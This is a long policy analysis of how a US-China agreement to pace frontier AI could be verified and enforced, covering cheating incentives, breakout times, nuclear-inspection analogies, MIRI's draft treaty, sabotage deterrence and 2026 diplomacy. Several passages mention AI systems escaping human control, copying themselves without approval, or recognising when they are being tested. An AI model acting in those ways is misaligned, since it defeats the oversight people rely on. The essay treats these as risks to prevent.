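In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. In the main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully therefore gains 0.7, while one that gets caught loses 1.5 because the other country starts racing again. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

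But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would pay for. This deterrence protects B only if A's leaders do a similar calculation and reach the same answer.

### When the prize is decisive

The argument weakens if cheating could give a country a decisive advantage. As the table's third row shows, a gain of 1,000 raises the required chance of detection to 96%, and a gain of 10,000 would raise it to 99.6%. No method of finding small covert sites comes close to that. The penalty may also disappear, because a country that has already won can prevent others from punishing it.

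Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He doubts that AI could make a first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep the weapons' controls off any network. If Fearon is right, even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so *G* is large but not unlimited.

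Leaders' beliefs about *G* matter more than its true size. Karl Mueller makes this point about preventive attacks in the same collection, and it applies equally to cheating. A government that wrongly expects AI to give it total victory will be just as tempted to cheat as one that is right.

Fear of losing control makes cheating less attractive. Suppose state A values a secret victory at 1,000 but sees a 10% chance that its AI will escape control, an outcome it values at −10,000. Its expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −100, so it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. However, the governments most inclined to cheat are probably those most confident that they can control their AI.

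### Detection has to come in time

If B finds out after A has won, detection is useless. The agreement therefore has to satisfy a second condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

For AI, breakout time runs until A gains the advantage the agreement was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, A's 300,000 missing chips could reach the cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 96 days. If B's inspectors take 60 days to notice, the two governments argue for 20 and B needs another 30 to respond, the response takes 110 days in total and comes two weeks too late.

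Faster checks also reduce what A can gain before B reacts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that verify compliance almost in real time. A cheating country would then have to finish any decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

Gan's main finding is that breakout time can shrink even while both countries comply with the agreement. In the example, the follower starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because about 80% of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries and it now has fewer left to copy. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project moves faster the later it starts.

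| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Weakest monitoring that deters it: average months to find a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 |

The figures in the last column can be longer than the catch-up times because a 32% chance of finding the project in time is enough to deter it. After about 19 months, monitoring would cost the two countries more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. Needing two months to respond would shorten the 19 months to 11. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, the agreement would be worth more to them and could last more than 25 months.

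Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it, although in Gan's simulation a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, and it suggests that a long pause should also limit the supply of chips. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let the United States and China cap annual chip production so that neither could stockpile chips for a rapid breakout.

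Closely matched rivals have less time to detect cheating. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were level, any secret advance would put the cheating country ahead at once. An agreement could then work only if a small lead was not decisive.

### What nuclear inspectors count as a dangerous amount

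Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how much missing material matters and how soon they must notice the loss. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

The time limit depends on how much work the material still needs. The agency's rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in about the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The estimates of that time assume that the state has already built and tested everything else. The table compares them with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

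| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Even these goals leave gaps. A fully prepared state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have bomb parts before the next one. The agency acknowledges that it cannot provide "absolute assurance". It aims instead to deter states through the risk of early detection, but considers the strength of that deterrent essentially impossible to quantify.

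For AI, a significant quantity would be an amount of computation. At the speed assumed for A's chips, the cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP equals about 29 million chip-days (one chip running for one day). If B needs 90 days to detect a violation, decide how to respond, and act, its inspectors must account for all but about 320,000 of A's chips. Under MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, they would have to account for all but about 320.

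An AI agreement would also need different time limits for different assets. A hidden copy of a finished model is ready to use, so it is even more urgent than plutonium metal. A state could start a forbidden training run the same day on chips in a working data centre, but chips in a warehouse would first need a building to house them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve.

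The IAEA watches for small diversions of nuclear material that add up, as well as for large ones. AI inspectors would have to do the same, since a country could falsely report a few hundred chips a month as broken or combine the results of many small training runs.

Unlike the IAEA, they would also have to keep lowering the significant quantity as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given model halved every eight months, they would have to cut the quantity to an eighth in two years.

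### If AI does the research

Automated AI research could shorten breakout time much more abruptly. Suppose a covert team of human researchers would need 24 months to build a decisive system, and B needs six months to detect the project and respond. If AI systems double the speed of the work, the team needs 12 months, and B still has time to respond. At four times the speed, the team needs six months, which leaves B no margin. At ten times the speed, the team finishes in 2.4 months.

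David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, has argued that AI systems designing their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for any rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. A covert project would probably take longer than an open one because it would have fewer chips. Automation could also help B, for example through the AI-assisted inspections of data centres that Hendrycks and Khoja mention.

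The disagreement affects where to set a limit. A secret project starts from the best models its government already has, so the more capable the permitted models are, the less work is left to do in secret. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate research. If a pacing agreement allowed development past that point, inspectors would have to work faster as the models improved.

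### False alarms

The checks will also accuse honest parties. Suppose that 5% of parties cheat, that a check catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 parties, it flags 45 of the 50 that cheat and about 48 of the 950 that are honest. The chance that a flagged party is guilty is:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

A flagged party is therefore slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the check is good. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the same 90% as its "high" detection probability and says the false alarm rate is usually set at 5% or less. If only 1% of parties cheated, a flagged party would be guilty 15% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an agreement between two countries, A and B. If B thought before the inspection that there was a 5% chance that A was cheating, and A then failed the check, B should raise that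 estimate to 49%.

A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, a party that fails both checks is guilty about 94% of the time. But requiring two failures catches only 81% of cheats instead of 90%, and the second check takes some of the time available before breakout. An interview or a visit would be more informative than a second sensor of the same design, which would probably share the first one's errors.

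False alarms limit how heavy an automatic penalty can be. If honest parties face a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty of 40, they lose 2 on average. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then rises from 20% to 24%, because complying is less attractive. With a penalty of 400, honest parties would lose 20 on average, twice the gain from undetected cheating, and might prefer to leave the agreement.

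States therefore need a forum in which an accused party can explain itself before anyone punishes it. The IAEA assesses suspected violations in stages. Inconsistent records are a "discrepancy", which may have an innocent explanation. A discrepancy involving a significant quantity of material, or a refusal to let inspectors in, is a possible "anomaly". A finding of non-compliance is a separate judgement. Such stages might have helped in the 1980s, when Washington publicly accused Moscow of likely violating a limit on nuclear tests. The accusation depended on a disputed correction for how rock in Kazakhstan affected seismic estimates of the explosions' size.

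### Suspension, sanctions and force

If the explanation fails, B's easiest response is to suspend its own obligations. It can do this quickly, alone and without attacking anyone, and it can resume compliance later. But suspension restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

For this reason A may not believe the threat. Gan shows that B will carry it out only if what B recovers by racing is worth more than the extra cost and danger, as it is in the main example. In a version of the model where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather wait and let the follower overtake it, so the threat is not credible until about six months into the pause, when safety research has made a race more survivable. The governments most afraid of AI are therefore the least able to deter cheating by threatening to race. They could threaten something smaller, such as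 resuming only the work they need to avoid falling behind.

Sanctions do not add to the danger from AI, but they work slowly. After leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and Scher and colleagues concede that the resulting UN sanctions did not stop its programme. Cutting off chips would hurt a country that needed new ones for a long project, but it would do little against one that already had enough to finish its project in three months, since AI chips typically stay useful for a few years.

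A faster option would be to switch chips off remotely. MIRI's draft allows for devices that could disable declared chips when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. But a country that accepted these devices would give its rival some influence over its computers, and hidden chips without the devices could not be switched off this way.

Force can be quick, and governments have used it against weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet program, with which the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010; the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it obstructed inspectors; and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States and China attacked each other's data centres. Bombing a data centre also cannot destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

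### The enforcement clauses in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft contains unusually detailed rules for all of this. An Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. A party that suspects another notifies it and the council. The accused must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
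2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection on credible information. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

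If everyone cooperated, the deadlines would let inspectors enter a suspected site within about a week, while a thousand H100s would need 29 days to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But MIRI explains that the council acts by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries must also approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would have to decide how to respond based on the evidence it already had.

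The draft lets a state with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence take Protective Actions without waiting for the council. The state must publicly declare the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions or treat them as aggression. A government whose data centres had been attacked might not keep that promise. The clause also applies to countries that never signed the agreement.

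A state could not escape by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. By comparison, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, so most of them require at least that long. After leaving, the state would remain subject to Protective Actions.

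Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act against such a threat whatever the treaty said, and that explicit rules make the consequences clearer and abuse less likely. This is reasonable if everyone agrees that superintelligence would kill them all, but a government that disagrees may see the clause as advance permission for a rival to bomb it.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter each other without waiting for a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed about to win total dominance or escape control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like MAIM may happen by default, and describes how sabotage could escalate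 from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

The proposal has some practical basis. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that intelligence agencies need little justification to prepare attacks on a rival's computers. To make threats orderly, they want states to announce what would provoke sabotage, above all fully automated AI research. States would start with mild measures and keep talking to each other.

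Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival, because a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. In the deterrence condition, *P* is then close to zero, so detection would have to be nearly certain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

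The critics' greater fear is that MAIM could start a war. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might attack too early because it has poor intelligence about a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress would be harder to observe than the proposal assumes. If the evidence were only as good as the single check in the false-alarm example, about half of all attacks would hit an innocent country. That country might retaliate, and rivals who expected this might strike harder the first time. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks a state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

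Nuclear deterrence avoids part of this problem because it punishes an attack that everyone can see. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM does not work this way. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether states could rely on retaliation or even tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage is pre-emption, but say that it therefore needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. They also defend vague red lines. American generals have suggested, without giving a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by bringing down the US power grid.

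Their best reply is that the danger comes from the race, and that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed it. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war to watching a rival win. That is plausible, but a public doctrine could still make attacks more likely by making them seem normal. Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms of MAIM include transparency and verification, which brings their position close to MIRI's draft. The draft also relies on sabotage as a last resort, but it first gives states limits, inspectors and a procedure for answering an accusation.

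Two of the RAND critics have worked on alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the United States resilient enough that it need not panic if a rival seemed about to build human-level AI first. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to attack, and its rival would gain less by cheating, which lowers *G*. Resilience achieves this without accusations or attacks, but it would not stop a secret project from losing control of its own AI.

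## Would the United States and China accept such an agreement?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on AI or any way of verifying one. They had agreed to discuss the risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. Going further would be hard for both, because the United States would lose its lead if the limit were equal, and China would stay behind if it were not.

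### Three meetings in 2026

The two governments already had one narrow understanding about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026).

Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026, Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as two risks that needed the leaders' attention, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The meeting's main result was a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. According to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks.

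On 20 September, Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own account of the results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

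The two texts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", while China's State Council wrote "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. This difference in terms will matter only when someone has to decide whether the agreement covers a particular system.

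Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Describing the American plans on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

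Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention a limit, inspections or military AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026),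 from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported a further agreement on guardrails but did not explain what they would be.

| Subject | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | In both governments' published texts |
| Channel for AI incidents | In both texts, without a public definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | An American expectation |
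| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent's spoken account |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, without details |
| Limit on compute, capabilities or pace | None agreed |
| Verification | None agreed |

### What each government wants

The American government mainly wants to stay ahead. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent thinks that lead is the best defence against Chinese models that he calls "dangerous" and says people are using in cyberattacks. The two presidents were far apart in public on the day they met in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

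Some Americans doubt that China would keep a serious agreement. A former State Department expert on arms control with Russia made this case for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is largely unwilling to make robust commitments or abide by them. If that is right, talks would give China prestige and information in return for little. The United States could test this fairly easily by asking China to do something specific, such as declare the chips in one data centre.

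China speaks more warmly of cooperation in public but is equally vague about limits. Xi said in September that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and called on them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. A few days later, the Chinese government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

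In 2023, China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* had already called for AI to remain under human control, so Xi's words in Shenzhen were not a new concession. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies or coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. Those passages are aimed at American export controls, so China has tied safety to access to technology from the start.

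The Chinese government also wants the United States to treat it as an equal. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) describes the relationship the two presidents want as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". An American columnist in Townhall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

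The experts quoted in Global Times were just as suspicious of American calls for a slowdown. But Chinese scientists have helped develop the case for limits. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in calling for red lines on AI, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Dong's article on Tsinghua's website supports outside checks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the September agreements as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

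Each government has reason to doubt that the other's promises would last. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Xi again warned Trump about Taiwan. China saw the United States leave the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A treaty would bind the next American president more firmly than other agreements, but it would need 67 votes in the Senate.

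### An equal limit or an American lead?

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries accept the same cap. American companies reach the cap first and stop. Chinese companies reach it some months later, and the United States loses its lead. The United States could keep its lead only if China had a lower cap for as long as the agreement lasted.

States have agreed to unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan accepted partly because it could not afford to outbuild them, and because they promised not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An unequal limit can therefore last for some years, but it gives the weaker party a reason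 to leave as soon as it can afford a race.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI development that puts it permanently in second place. In their view, the United States would have to offer a deal that binds both countries and be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get China to accept it.

Some invented numbers show when such a threat is needed. Suppose, as before, that leading in AI is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. The United States has a 70% chance of winning a race and China has 30%, and for the moment nobody can lose control. Racing is then worth:

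United States: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76

China: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44

Each country would sign only a deal worth at least as much to it as it expects from racing, which is 76 units for one and 44 for the other. If an agreement creates 120 units of value for the two to divide, they have nothing to bargain over, because 76 and 44 already add up to 120. A risk that the race ruins both countries, an outcome worth 0 to each, lowers what they expect from racing and so gives them something to bargain over.

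| Chance that a race ruins both | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| 20% | 61 | 35 | 24 |
| 50% | 38 | 22 | 60 |

An equal deal gives each country 60. China would accept that at any level of risk, but the United States would accept it only if the chance of ruin were above about 21%. If the deal instead froze the American lead and gave China only 30, China would accept it only if the chance of ruin were above about 32%. Which country is harder to win over therefore depends on whether the terms are equal.

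A trade threat has a similar effect to fear. If the United States could impose restrictions that left China 14 worse off for refusing, China's minimum would fall from 44 to 30 even if there were no danger. But a country pressured into signing will look for a way out of the agreement, whereas fear makes a country want it to work.

The gap between the two countries may also be closing. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). China is much further behind in chips. A narrower gap would make equal terms easier for Americans to accept, since they would be giving up less. But cheating would also be more tempting, as it is for any closely matched rivals.

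### Trade pressure and export controls

The United States escalated a trade war with China in 2025, though not over AI safety, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The two governments then agreed to a truce and, Ng reports, have extended it to 10 January 2027. China can evidently hurt the United States in return, so a threat to restrict trade over AI would be credible only if the American government were willing to accept that harm despite pressure from companies and farmers to give in.

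Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips during negotiations, to protect its lead. This is compatible with Goldstein and Salib's proposal up to a point, because China wants chips and the United States could offer them. The controls may slow China down either way, but they give it a reason to sign only if the United States would lift them in return.

The two ideas could be compatible if the United States kept the controls during talks and stated in advance which ones it would relax after a deal. For example, China might receive a fixed number of chips a year once inspectors could confirm that the chips stayed in registered data centres. Americans who worry about China's armed forces would still object, because China could use the chips for military work even if inspectors had counted them.

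The government has already given up some of this leverage. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Trump had apparently received nothing from China in return for his December 2025 decision to allow chip sales. It also noted that China's plan to build its own AI supply chain long predates the American restrictions. By November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for it, although AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* had earlier cited reports of Chinese orders for more than two million. Offering American chips will achieve little if China can do without them, but the offer will stay valuable for a while if China's own chips are "many years behind", as Bessent thinks.

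Americans disagree about the export controls. AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing. That policy would be steadier than denying China as many chips as possible, but if Goldstein and Salib are right, China would reject a treaty that made the advantage permanent. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and requiring controlled chips to be able to verify their location. The location rule would be useful under either policy, because inspectors need the same technology to check compliance with a limit.

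Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. They may strengthen the American position in later talks, but China could not have avoided them by accepting a limit on AI, because nobody had offered it one.

### What an agreement would cost

The most widespread cost would be delay. AI may produce medicines and cheaper energy, and people would get them later. Suppose that an agreement delays medical advances by two years, and that those advances would have saved a million lives a year. The delay costs two million lives. If the alternative carries some risk of killing all eight billion people alive, the agreement saves as many lives as it costs when it lowers that risk by:

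2 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.025 percentage points

People who take extinction seriously will think this threshold is easy to meet, but those who put the risk at almost nothing will see only the two million deaths. The calculation also depends on governments and companies using the time well, because merely postponing a dangerous model saves nobody. However, pacing would leave today's models in use, and doctors and scientists are still finding uses for them.

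Inspections would put different secrets at risk in each country. American companies have more to lose as long as their methods are better. Some leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, already publish their models' weights, so the Chinese government would probably worry more about inspectors learning where its computing facilities are, how it protects them, and which sites its armed forces use. Equal inspection rights would therefore seem unequal to both sides. Negotiators could let each country protect different things, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they covered warheads and limited the use of X-rays.

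Giving up their lead in AI would be the largest concession for Americans. Those who call a slowdown disarmament would object even if China were bound too, though the lead is worth much less if the leading country could not control its AI. A deal could soften the loss by letting the United States stay ahead in areas the deal does not limit, such as the number of ordinary users its data centres serve.

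An agreement would also give a lot of power to those who run it. Officials who approve each large training run could decide which companies grow, and may favour those with friends in government. MIRI's draft would at first put two governments in charge of the council, and they could use their control over chips to hold back countries that posed no danger. They might also keep the best models for themselves while restricting everyone else's.

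Competition currently limits some of this power. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, quoted in China Daily, expects fiercer competition to pass AI's gains from developers to users. A strict cap might increase competition by helping smaller companies catch up with the leaders, but licences that only a few companies could get would reduce it. To limit abuse, the parties could publish their reasons for each licence they refuse, let companies appeal to someone outside the licensing office, and make the regime expire unless both countries renew it. The drawback of an expiry date is that the regime could lapse, as New START did.

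### Britain, the United Nations and countries that stay out

An agreement between two countries would bind only their own companies, while the dangers and costs would affect everyone. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider one. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the beneficial use of AI.

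The G20 is a practical place to start because it includes the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which together contain most of the companies that make AI chips and the machines that print them. The announced subjects would provide two parts of a trust-but-verify agreement, declarations and outside checks, but they do not include a limit. G20 members normally act by consensus, so either the United States or China could reduce the compact to general principles.

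Taiwan is not a member, but no register of chips would work without TSMC. China would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. Governments solved a similar problem at the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China joined. An AI agreement could use the same wording or deal directly with TSMC.

The main argument for the United Nations is its legitimacy. Most of the people an AI disaster would harm live outside the two leading countries, and the UN is the only body where nearly all their governments have a seat. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Smaller states could use these to ask for shared benefits and a say in how much risk is acceptable. But Trump rejects global regulation, and the UN cannot force the United States or China to accept inspections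 because each can veto Security Council action.

A UN process can follow bilateral talks. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two countries had not yet agreed on it. Other countries negotiated changes, the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and signing began the next month. The two powers had settled the hardest questions between themselves first. The other states got a promise of help with civilian nuclear power, but many still complain that the treaty lets a few countries keep their weapons.

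The lower the cap on training, the more dangerous a country that stayed out would be. Suppose country C has 50,000 advanced chips, each as fast as those of A and B. It would take about 19 months to complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the cap in the imaginary agreement. If the cap were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, C could exceed it in about 14 hours. A high cap would give A and B time to persuade C or to stop selling it chips. A halt would need nearly every country with a large data centre to join from the start.

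Acting together, the United States and China could put a lot of pressure on a country outside the agreement. They could refuse to sell it chips, repair its equipment or let its companies rent their computers, and they could offer it access to safe models if it joined. If the United States and its allies imposed the embargo without China, China could supply the country with Chinese chips. The two governments might also be tempted to use such a country as a loophole. A Chinese or American company could rent a data centre there and train a model that would be illegal at home, so the agreement would have to count the chips a country's companies use abroad towards that country's limit.

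### From incident reports to limits

Since neither government is ready for a limit, several experts propose starting smaller. At an October Brookings event reported by China Daily, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which the two countries could exchange limited information about worrying incidents, beginning with what is already public and gradually sharing more. Chan thinks the talks need official approval from Beijing even if they achieve little at first.

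Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on problems that developers in both countries face. They could compare ways of testing for loss of control, building test environments that models cannot escape, and evaluating models that recognise a test. He hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also recommended that the governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research, but called for the same talks to cover pacing.

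These ideas fit into a sequence in which each stage prepares the next.

| Stage | What the two countries would do | What it would contribute to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Agree what counts as an incident and exchange short accounts | Evidence of how often control fails, and a possible trigger for tighter rules |
| Shared tests | Run the same tests on their own models and compare methods | Measurements that both countries understand |
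| Joint trials of verification | Test monitoring equipment together on a small set of chips | Known error rates, and tools that neither country built alone |
| Limits | Declare chips and keep below an agreed cap | The agreement itself |

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. In his view, the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, so he would work on standards, principles and guidelines. This is a good argument against negotiating a cap in January, but a weaker one against preparing for a cap, because incident reports and joint trials would produce the missing data.

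The main objection to a staged approach is that the early stages can replace the later ones. Leaders can take credit for announcing a hotline at a summit while AI companies carry on as before. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. The 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but testing continued, and a treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force.

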